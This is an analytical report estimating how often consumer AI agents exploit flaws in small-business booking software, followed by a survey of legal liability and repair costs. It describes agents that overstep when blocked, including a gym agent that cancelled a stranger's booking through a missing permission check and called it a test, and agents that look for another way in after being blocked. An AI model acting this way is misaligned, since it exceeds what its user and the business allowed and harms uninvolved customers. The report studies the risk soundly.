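If people gave AI agents 50 million tasks a month on small businesses' websites and apps, the agents might exploit flaws in that software 10 to 5,000 times a month. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how often a consumer's agent oversteps when it meets an obstacle. Nobody appears to have counted these exploits either, so an estimate has to start with how many people use agents and what the agents do.

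### Muse, Dots and their users

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, book travel and buy things, on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to Meta's internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

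OpenAI first offered its personal agents, called Dots, only to Pro subscribers. On 2 December it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the US can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. Signing in makes agents more likely to reach flaws like the gym's, which only members could exploit. Requiring users to approve purchases would not necessarily cover a cancellation, which costs the user nothing.

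### How much traffic agents send

Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, or 0.35% of visitors excluding ordinary bots. Packer runs a detection service with only a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots.

The share was lower in Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), which covers 979 shopping sites. On the busiest day, 28 November, these sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human ones, a ratio of about 0.09%. Clarity, a free tool that shows owners how visitors use their sites, had picked the shops with the most agent traffic. They averaged more than half a million human sessions each that day, so they are poor evidence for agent use on a neighbourhood gym's site.

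Agent traffic has grown fast but unevenly. HUMAN Security, which protects websites from unwanted bots, measured 2.6 times as much of it in October as in September and about eight times as much as in August (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Its competitor DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from agents' browsers in August and 58.2 million in September (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). But in May, traffic from the two agents that were then largest had fallen (PPC Land, *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*). One of them, Perplexity's Comet, went from 47% of agent traffic that month to 3.6% in October. Packer warns that extrapolating from such early growth can produce absurdly high forecasts.

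Most agent visits are for research. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Microsoft Clarity detected a purchase in 0.20% of its 5.1 million agent sessions over the holidays, and a person may have completed some of those purchases.

The lower figures above are a better guide to how often agents try to complete a transaction than an earlier Clarity study, which reported a checkout step in 25% of agent sessions. The study covered 5.2 million sessions on 230,511 sites between 13 August and 9 September, but Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, calculated that its percentages are based on fewer than a quarter of those sessions. Agents can also reach a checkout without buying anything. The number of attempted transactions matters because an agent that only compares prices has little occasion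 to misuse a flaw.

### Published forecasts

The closest published forecast is from the research company Gartner, which expects that by 2028, 25% of corporate security breaches will trace back to the abuse of AI agents. *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026) reports that Gartner blames poor management of software permissions. The forecast concerns large organizations, and abuse could include attackers taking over a company's own agent, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents would incidentally exploit flaws in small-business software, for example by wrongly cancelling a gym booking.

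Other predictions are vaguer. Axios wrote after the gym case that billions of agents could soon act for people and multiply the consequences of every loophole. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) collects experts' warnings about risks ranging from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a survey figure, but it is a share of companies, and a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day could be included after a single mistake.

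Forecasts of adoption have been both too high and too low. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, first expected bots to overtake human traffic at the end of 2027, then moved the date to early 2027. They did so in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That is still a plan, and users can leave an agent quickly, as Comet's fall shows.

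### A simple estimate

The number of incidents in a month can be estimated by multiplying four quantities:

monthly incidents = tasks on small-business services × share that meet an obstacle × share of those in which the agent steps outside permitted use × share of those in which a usable flaw exists

An obstacle might be a full class, a members-only price or a limit on how early customers can book. The table works through three cases, and all its inputs are assumptions.

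| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Share that meet an obstacle | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tasks that meet an obstacle | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Share in which the agent oversteps | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tasks in which the agent oversteps | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Share in which a usable flaw exists | 4% | 10% | 20% |
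| **Incidents a month** | **10** | **250** | **5,000** |

The high case has 500 times as many incidents as the low one. The agent's propensity to overstep accounts for a factor of 100 and the flaw rate for a factor of five. With everything else at its middle value, varying the propensity would give a range of 25 to 2,500 incidents, and varying the flaw rate would give 100 to 500.

Even in the high case, only one task in 10,000 ends in an incident. Most users would never see an incident, and few would have reason to stop using their agent.

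Agents probably do fewer than 50 million tasks a month on small businesses' services today, but they could reach that number in 2027. If the sites in Clarity's earlier study had seen the same eightfold growth that HUMAN measured, they would now receive about 40 million agent sessions a month. Only some of those sessions would count as separate small-business tasks, because many of the sites belong to large companies, most sessions are only browsing, and one errand may involve several sites. But the estimate also leaves out Muse and the many sites that run Clarity but were not in the study. The number of incidents is proportional to the number of tasks, so with 5 million tasks the three cases would give 1, 25 and 500 incidents.

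The 5% obstacle rate is not based on any data. The closest evidence for the agent's propensity comes from OpenAI, which replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of runs. If 5% of those tasks met an obstacle and all the misbehaviour followed one, the rate per obstacle would be about 1.3%, slightly above the high case. The rate for errands should be lower, because coding agents have more freedom than a booking agent and many of the flagged actions probably had nothing to do with another organization's system, but the high case is still plausible.

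The flaw rates are close to what outside scans of small sites have found, but a flaw counts here only if it helps with the task. For example, a leaked list of email addresses wouldn't count if the task is booking a Pilates class, because it doesn't help anyone get a place.

Many incidents would also do little harm. Aikido's very small test had nine early bookings for every two cancellations. If real incidents split the same way, about 45 of the 250 in the middle case would be cancellations, which take something directly from another customer.

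### One flaw in many shops

The formula treats every task as separate, but small businesses often share software. Suppose one vendor's product handles 2% of the tasks, or a million a month. In the middle case, agents would overstep in 50 of them. All 50 could become incidents if the product has a usable flaw; otherwise none would. The average across such vendors is still five incidents a month, but one vendor in ten would have 50 and the rest would have none.

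Agents would rarely expose a flaw in a small site's own code this way. The sites in Clarity's earlier study had an average of 23 agent sessions each in four weeks. Under the middle-case assumptions, a site with that traffic and a usable flaw would have an incident about once every 67 years, or about once every eight years with eight times the traffic. The holiday-home owner who builds his own booking site is therefore unlikely to have this problem soon unless his site gets far more agent traffic than most, and flaws in popular booking products are a more urgent worry.

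Sharing also speeds up repair. If one incident in 100 led somebody to report the flaw, the vendor with 50 incidents a month would wait about two months for the first report, and one repair could then protect every shop. The wait could be much longer if most incidents go unnoticed, and the vendor might ignore the report.

### Copies of the same agent

Agents' mistakes are not independent either, because many copies of the same model may well respond to the same gap in similar ways. Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN measured in October, and agents from Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%.

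A change to one popular agent could therefore affect the total number of incidents more than a change in thousands of small businesses. If Muse handled 59% of the tasks and an update raised its propensity from 0.1% to 1%, monthly incidents in the middle case would rise from 250 to about 1,580, even if every other agent stayed the same. An update that lowered its propensity would spread just as fast. No published test shows where Muse falls in this range.

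### What could raise or lower the total

Better training should lower the total number of incidental exploits. OpenAI's rate of serious misbehaviour in coding tasks roughly halved between two models, while the agent traffic HUMAN measured grew eightfold in two months. The rate of misbehaviour would have to fall by seven-eighths to offset that growth. Traffic can't keep growing that fast for long, so better training may eventually offset the growth.

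Official interfaces for agents could remove many obstacles. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", but told investors that adoption would be uneven. Microsoft is approaching this from the business's side. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) describes AI assistants for local businesses' websites that can make appointments through Square, Calendly and other scheduling tools.

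An official interface could specify what agents may do, but it wouldn't fix a missing permission check on the server behind it. A vendor that forgot the check for its app could also forget it for the agent interface. Small vendors will probably be the last to adopt such interfaces.

Blocking agents might prevent some exploits, since an agent that can't load a booking page can't misuse it, but it might also cause others, since some agents respond to a block by looking for another way in. Few sites block bots well at present. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through.

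More AI-written software could add flaws, but this would affect the number of incidents less than the agents' behaviour would. Doubling the flaw rate in the middle case to 20% would result in 500 incidents a month, fewer than a tenfold rise in the agents' propensity to exploit flaws would produce.

The formula also leaves out agents that use a flaw without meeting any obstacle. If a gym's server accepts a booking six months ahead, an agent may never learn that the gym only allows bookings up to two weeks ahead. Such cases could outnumber the rest, because the agent doesn't have to decide to break a rule.

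### The Google Web Accelerator

Ordinary browsing software has caused unintended damage on websites before. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Some of those links were commands, and Jason Fried's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, warned developers that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including "delete this" and "cancel that".

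Many sites showed an "Are you sure?" message before deleting anything, but the accelerator ignored the message, as Fried wrote in a passage that Gruber (2005) quotes. Willison (2005) noted in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this happened even inside password-protected applications. 37signals found out when customers reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, its online organizer. The company was "stumped until we dug a little deeper", according to the longer quotation in *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator*.

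People disagreed about who was at fault. Under the web's rules, a request that only fetches a page shouldn't change anything, so the sites had been badly built. The programmer Ian Bicking replied that "shouldn't" does not mean "can't", and that Google should have designed its program for the web as it actually was. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals compared the accelerator to a faulty car in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*. The accelerator later came back with the same problem, and Bicking complained in *Google at it again* that the new version was worse.

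The episode resembles incidental exploitation. The users only wanted faster browsing, and the program acted with their logins. The sites' developers had assumed people would press buttons in the expected way, much as the gym's vendor apparently had. Repairing thousands of sites would have taken far longer than changing one program.

The main difference is who was harmed. The accelerator deleted records that its users were entitled to delete, so there was no authorization flaw, and the customers who were harmed noticed and complained. The gym's agent removed someone else from the queue, and that person may never have learned why.

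The accelerator was also predictable. It followed links without considering what they did, so it triggered the flaw almost every time a page contained a link it would fetch, and a developer could reproduce the damage. An agent, by contrast, may cancel a stranger's booking in one conversation and refuse in the next. A program can follow a technical rule to avoid fetching certain links, but there is no single rule like this for agents, because an agent has to work out whose booking it is about to change.

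The precedent suggests that people quickly notice harm to the user, but it gives less reason to expect this when the harm falls on strangers. It also gives little reason to expect one public dispute to settle the matter. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, observed that web engineers had already argued about fetching pages in advance in the late 1990s.

### Deliberate attacks

These estimates exclude people who use AI to attack a business on purpose. The formula doesn't describe attackers because they choose targets that have flaws and don't wait for an obstacle. One attacker with a script could cancel more than 5,000 bookings in a single popular product, which is more than the high case for a whole month. Axios reports that OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton expects attackers to deploy groups of cooperating agents.

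Counting incidental and deliberate exploits together would make the total useless for deciding what to repair. Better training and clearer interfaces could reduce incidental exploits but would not affect a determined attacker, who can choose a different model. A permission check on the server would stop both kinds of exploit.

In practice, it is difficult to tell incidental exploits from deliberate attacks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions recorded by the security company Arkose Labs between July and September carried no verified identity. A vendor that finds a wrongful cancellation may not know whether it was made by a person, an agent running a user's errand or an attacker's agent. Even with full records, the vendor would need to know what the user asked for.

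### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities below are judgements, and anyone can check the outcomes from public sources.

| Forecast, by 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A news organization, AI company or government agency describes another case in which a consumer's agent used an authorization flaw in a business's software during an ordinary errand | 75% |
| A vendor or platform confirms that consumers' agents, without any intended attack, used one flaw in ways that affected at least 100 customers | 10% |
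| A model developer or independent evaluator publishes a rate of incidental exploitation in real consumer tasks, with the number of tasks it examined | 25% |
| Agent sessions reach 1% of human sessions on the shopping sites in Microsoft Clarity's 2027 Black Friday analysis | 35% |
| A vendor of booking software for small businesses supports the Personal Agent Protocol | 55% |

The 75% chance of another public case is based on the three estimates and assumes that one incident in 1,000 becomes public. Over 13 months, the low case would produce an average of 0.13 public cases, the middle case about 3 and the high case 65. The chance of at least one would be 12%, 96% and almost 100%, respectively. If the low, middle and high cases have probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, the overall chance is about 72%. Growing press interest in agents raises it slightly, to 75%.

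A flaw that affects 100 customers is quite plausible. In the middle case, the vendor with 2% of the tasks and a usable flaw would have 100 incidents in two months, though not all would affect another customer. The probability is only 10% because the vendor would also have to notice the pattern, attribute it to agents and admit it publicly, and the gym's vendor has refused to discuss a single case.

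OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rates of unwanted behaviour from coding work and internal monitoring, so a rate for consumer tasks would be a natural next step. But developers may be reluctant to examine customers' private tasks or publish an embarrassing number. They would also need to know what the business permitted.

For agents to reach 1% of human sessions, their share would have to grow about elevenfold in a year. The opening of Dots to more subscribers and Meta's plans for Muse both make this possible. The latest growth was more modest. Agent sessions rose 23% in Thanksgiving week, compared with 16% for human sessions, and Meta was paying Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase for part of that time. Official interfaces would also move some agents off the websites that Clarity measures. If Clarity publishes no comparable figure, this forecast is void.

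It is slightly more likely than not that a booking vendor will support Meta's protocol. Shopify's involvement should help the standard reach small merchants, and several scheduling companies already connect to Microsoft's assistants. However, vendors could adopt a rival standard instead, or Meta could focus on shops first.

Better data on how often agents exploit the flaws they encounter would narrow the estimates most. A developer could test its agent on simulated bookings with a missing permission check and count how often the agent exploited the flaw. If it never did so in 30,000 runs with an obstacle, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate in those tests was below 0.01%. About 3,000 runs without exploitation would rule out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level. The runs would have to cover many different businesses and obstacles, and the agent would have to treat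 them as real.

Traffic is easier to measure. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* tracks agents and bots across more than 5,000 websites, and a breakdown by business size and trade would show how many visits go to small businesses. Clarity's new dashboard can record logins and appointment bookings by agents. It also offers simulations that test whether agents can complete a task, and totals from these could replace the guess that agents meet an obstacle in 5% of tasks.

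Vendors could supply the remaining figures without identifying any agents. They could search their records for cancellations by people who neither held the booking nor had permission to manage it, and publish that number alongside the total.

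## Who is liable under present law

If an AI agent cancels a stranger's paid booking, the stranger's most reliable claim is for a refund from the business that took the booking. Criminal law probably doesn't apply to a user who never foresaw the cancellation. Claims for anything more than a refund, such as lost wages, are uncertain everywhere and seldom worth the cost of suing.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the Australian firm Thomsons, analysed the gym case for the ABC. According to The Next Web, he starts from the principle that software is not a legal person and so can't be liable. The parties who could be liable are the user, the maker of the agent software, the model developer and the operator of the vulnerable system. Delaney thinks a reckless individual or the supplier of a faulty service could already be liable. The outcome would depend on what the user had authorized, what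 risks people could reasonably have anticipated and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Much of Australian consumer law applies only to business activity, so it could cover the vendor and the gym but probably not a member who books his own class.

### What a user must know to commit a crime

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorization, with a maximum sentence of two years. Restricted data means data behind an access control, such as a login. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to cause the access or change and knew it was unauthorized. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. In the United States, the main provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information.

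A user who asks an agent for a class and learns afterwards that it removed someone has neither the intent nor the knowledge. If the user then told the agent to remove the next person too, the user would have both.

All three countries also have offences for damaging data, and a wrongful cancellation could count as damage. For some of these, recklessness about the damage can be enough. But prosecutors in Australia and the UK must still prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorized, and the American offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access without authorization. A user who carelessly gives an agent too much freedom would therefore probably not be guilty of any of these offences, so Delaney's point about recklessness may matter more in a civil claim.

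A harmless motive doesn't protect a user who has the required knowledge. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had tested a charity's donation website because he suspected it was fraudulent. The gym agent also described its cancellation as a test, but Bird says he hadn't asked for one.

### Whether a missing check counts as permission

A defendant could also argue that the server allowed the cancellation. The leading American case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Under that ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

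The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put something off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. If only technical barriers count, a booking with no permission check might not be off limits to other members.

Another American case came close to settling this. Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T server that did not require a password. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

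British law is less favourable to the defendant. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to open certain customers' accounts but had opened others. It held that permission to access some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. By that reasoning, a member who may cancel his own class has no right to cancel someone else's, even if the server accepts the request.

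### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling on agents so far concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's to access an account.

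The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Comet, Perplexity's assistant, runs on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes people and companies that gain access, and the court regarded the assistant as the customer's tool.

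This helps agent companies more than their users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling, but the law professor Eric Goldman asked in the post's comments where it leaves Perplexity's customers. If they are the ones who access the site, Amazon might be able to sue them. But the court rejected Amazon's interpretation partly because it could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

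Other agent companies can't be sure of the same protection. The court left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access. An agent that browses from its maker's servers would be a harder case, because those servers do contact the website. Goldman also recalled that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets, even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software.

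MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms for users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The evening before, Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, and told customers that unauthorized agents violate the conditions they agreed to.

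The dispute over Perplexity's assistant offers little guidance on cases involving a stranger's booking, because it concerns an agent working in its own user's account. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, such as negligence claims.

The CFAA would also be a poor way to recover the cost of one appointment, since civil claims of this kind require losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A vendor might reach that figure by counting staff time. The district judge counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet, but the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that point.

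### Negligence and the "AI did it" defence

To win a negligence claim, the stranger would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. The type of loss is often the main obstacle. Courts in Australia, the UK and the United States are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, those not caused by injury or damage to property. A lost appointment is usually a loss of this kind. Australian courts decide whether to make an exception partly by considering how vulnerable the claimant was, and a customer can do very little to protect a record on a vendor's server.

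Whether the harm was foreseeable also matters, and defendants may find it increasingly hard to argue that it wasn't. In its notice on the gym case, ASD pointed to its existing guidance, which warned that agents may find loopholes. A court would expect an AI company to know this from its own tests, but might expect less of someone who used an agent to book a Pilates class.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code). Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the bill, had much graver harms in mind than security flaws. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm.

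The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers agent users as well as companies. It doesn't make any of them automatically liable, since they can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault. For example, a user could argue that no reasonable person would have expected that asking an agent to book a class would lead to a stranger's removal. The rule doesn't cover a booking vendor that did not develop, modify or use the agent, so the vendor could still blame the agent.

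A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence without relying on a special law. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer. According to Pinsent Masons, the tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. The analogy with a personal agent is limited, because Air Canada was a business that provided the chatbot to its own customers.

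A free open-source project such as OpenClaw is probably the hardest party behind an agent to hold liable. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, and there may be no company with money to pay damages. A disclaimer binds only those who accept it, so a third party could still sue, but would have to prove negligence. A model developer has money, but can argue that it supplied a general-purpose model and that others chose the software, the permissions and the task.

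### Contracts between vendor, business and customer

Vendors' standard terms commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap liability for other losses, often at a few months' or a year's fees. With a one-year cap, a gym that pays A$200 a month might recover at most A$2,400, however many members it lost.

Countries differ in how far they let software vendors limit their liability by contract. The Australian Consumer Law treats a business as a consumer when it buys services for A$100,000 or less. Many small businesses, such as gyms, can therefore rely on the guarantee that a vendor will use due care and skill. The vendor can't exclude that guarantee, but for business software it can usually limit the remedy to supplying the service again or paying for a replacement. In the UK, a limit in a vendor's standard terms has to be reasonable. American courts mostly enforce these limits in contracts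 between businesses.

The University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026) describes a lecture in which Jeannie Paterson focused on contracts between businesses and sought to show that existing Australian contract law can respond to AI's mistakes. Contract law is more promising for a business let down by its own AI supplier than for someone who has no contract with the agent's user.

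Customers have stronger rights against the small business itself. In Australia and the UK, a business must provide services to consumers with reasonable care and can't contract out of that duty. Choosing an established booking vendor may well count as reasonable care, but a customer who has paid for an appointment can argue more simply that the business did not provide it. The Melbourne gym-goer had only a place on a waitlist, so the gym may have owed that person nothing.

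### Data-protection duties

A booking is personal data, so privacy law may require the business or its vendor to protect it. Australia's Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. The exemption does not cover health providers, so the Act applies to a small physiotherapy clinic but not to a hairdresser of the same size. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to remove the exemption, but Parliament's 2024 reforms left it in place, and it was still in force in 2025.

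A large booking vendor would exceed the turnover limit. It must take reasonable steps to protect personal information from unauthorized modification as well as theft, and a missing permission check could breach that duty. The regulator can order compensation. But the vendor has to notify people of a data breach only if serious harm is likely, and a lost haircut appointment would hardly ever cause serious harm.

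The GDPR and its British version have no such exemption from the duty to keep data secure. They count the loss or unauthorized alteration of personal data as a breach, and allow people to claim compensation for financial or other harm. The business is normally the "controller", which decides why the data are collected, and the vendor is its "processor". Both have security duties, so the business's customers may be able to claim against a vendor they have no contract with.

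The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. That would be difficult if the software never checked who owned a booking. For a stranger whose only loss is financial, a data protection claim is probably the best legal route in Europe to more than a refund, although most published disputes concern leaked data rather than cancelled appointments.

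California's privacy law applies mainly to larger businesses and lets people sue over a breach only if it exposed certain sensitive data.

### The EU's new rules on software

Two recent EU laws deal with insecure software, but neither gives much help to someone who loses an ordinary booking.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. A security flaw can make a product defective. The directive expressly covers software, including software that customers rent online, and has no general exemption for small vendors. AI developers count as manufacturers, and remain liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, which might protect a project like OpenClaw.

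EU countries must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes. Booking software already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless the vendor changes it substantially.

The directive covers a much narrower range of losses than of products. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that nobody uses professionally. Purely financial loss and privacy violations are not enough on their own. A customer might argue that a cancelled booking is destroyed data, but the salon uses the same record to run its business, and the directive excludes data with any professional use. If an agent cancelled a treatment through a clinic's software and the patient became seriously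 ill as a result, the patient could claim for the injury, and the vendor couldn't reduce its share of liability because the agent's user had contributed.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including protection against unauthorized access. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. It covers a downloadable app and any remote service by the same manufacturer that the app needs to work. It generally does not cover a booking service that customers reach only through a web browser. The same missing check could therefore fall under the Act if the vendor offers an app, but not if it offers only a website.

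Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act defines these as flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited. An agent that exploits a flaw while doing an ordinary task may not count as one, so a manufacturer could conclude that it need not report the flaw. The manufacturer would still have to report a severe security incident whatever the motive, but a few lost appointments probably wouldn't qualify. Small manufacturers have to report too, although they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

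The Act doesn't give customers compensation. It can help them indirectly, because a court may presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question.

### Insurance

Businesses can't count on insurance to cover losses caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they often wouldn't cover a cancelled booking anyway. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the insurer Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes those that could lead to mass claims. Such an exclusion could badly hurt a popular booking vendor if many agents misused the same flaw.

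### An example: a stranger's paid appointment

Suppose a customer prepays 100 (in dollars, pounds or euros) for a salon appointment and gives up 150 in wages to attend. A second customer asks an AI agent for the earliest free slot. The agent finds a missing permission check, cancels the first customer's appointment and books the slot for the second customer, who also pays 100. The second customer didn't expect the agent to do this, and the first customer finds out on arrival.

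The salon should refund the 100 in every jurisdiction. The table shows what could happen to the 150.

| Place | Best claim for the 150 | Main obstacle | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Against the salon under contract or consumer law, or a privacy complaint about a large vendor | The salon may have taken reasonable care, and privacy law probably exempts it | The customer |
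| United Kingdom | Against the salon or vendor under data-protection law | The customer must prove the breach and the loss | The customer, unless the salon or vendor settles |
| European Union | The same, since the new product liability rules exclude this loss | The same | The customer, unless the salon or vendor settles |
| California | Against the salon for breach of contract, or the user for negligence | The salon's terms may limit its liability, and the user can say the harm was unforeseeable | The customer |

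The customer would probably bear the 150 even where the law is favourable, because few people would sue over that amount. A group claim might be worthwhile if the same flaw had affected hundreds of customers.

The salon loses almost nothing, because it refunds 100 to one customer, receives 100 from the other and does one haircut, as it would have anyway. The vendor still collects its fee. The agent's user has an appointment and may not know how the agent got it.

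Even the refund may be hard to get. The salon's records could show what looks like an ordinary cancellation by the customer, and a salon that gives no refunds for late cancellations might in good faith keep both payments. The customer would then have to show that somebody else cancelled. In the UK and the EU, customers can ask for the personal data a business holds about them, which may include a record of the cancellation. A small Australian salon exempt from the Privacy Act has no duty under that Act to provide this data.

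## Who should pay for repair

The vendor should usually pay to repair faulty booking software, because it can fix the code for all its customers at once, while the businesses that rent the software can't fix it at all. It is less clear who should compensate people harmed before the repair, or who should pay for the continuing work of finding undiscovered flaws and making agents safer. A company that should pay one of these costs isn't necessarily responsible for the others.

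### A flaw shared by 2,000 gyms

Suppose a vendor serves 2,000 gyms and can fix a flaw for £20,000, or £10 per gym. If each gym instead paid £3,000 for its own security test, the total would be £6 million, and the vendor would still have to spend the £20,000 because the gyms cannot change the code. These figures are invented, but separate tests would cost far more than one repair under most plausible assumptions.

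The vendor should pay for the repair, mainly because it decides whether to make it. The vendor's owners need not bear the cost themselves, because the vendor can pass it on to customers through higher fees. If it raised its fees by £10, a gym with 300 members could recover the money by charging each member about 3 pence more.

The losses agents cause might not justify this repair on their own yet. In the middle estimate for wider agent use, a vendor with a usable flaw and a million agent tasks a month would have 50 incidents a month. If cancellations made up the same share of incidents as in Aikido's small test, about nine members would lose a place each month. At £20 a place, the losses would be about £2,200 a year, so the repair would take nine years to pay for itself. In the high estimate, the losses would be about £22,000 a year, and the repair would pay for itself in less than a year.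 A million tasks a month is 500 per gym, probably more than most gyms will see soon. But the same repair would also stop a spiteful member from cancelling everyone else's place in a class, and that could justify the cost on its own.

Compensation would be cheap by comparison. If agents carry out 50 million tasks a month across all small businesses, the middle case gives about 45 cancellations, which would cost £900 a month at £20 each. Even in the high case, with a loss of £250 for each cancelled customer, the total would be about £227,000 a month, or less than half a penny per task. Handling the claims could easily cost more than paying them. These figures exclude leaks of personal data and missed medical appointments, which could cost far more.

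### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the best-known argument for charging whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted accident law to minimize the total of three costs. The primary cost is the cost of accidents and of preventing them. The secondary cost arises when a loss falls on one person instead of being spread among many. The tertiary cost is the cost of running the legal system.

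Calabresi proposed strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider". Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A court would ask which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" of preventing the accident and to act on the result. It would not have to decide whether that party should have prevented this particular accident, which would save time and money.

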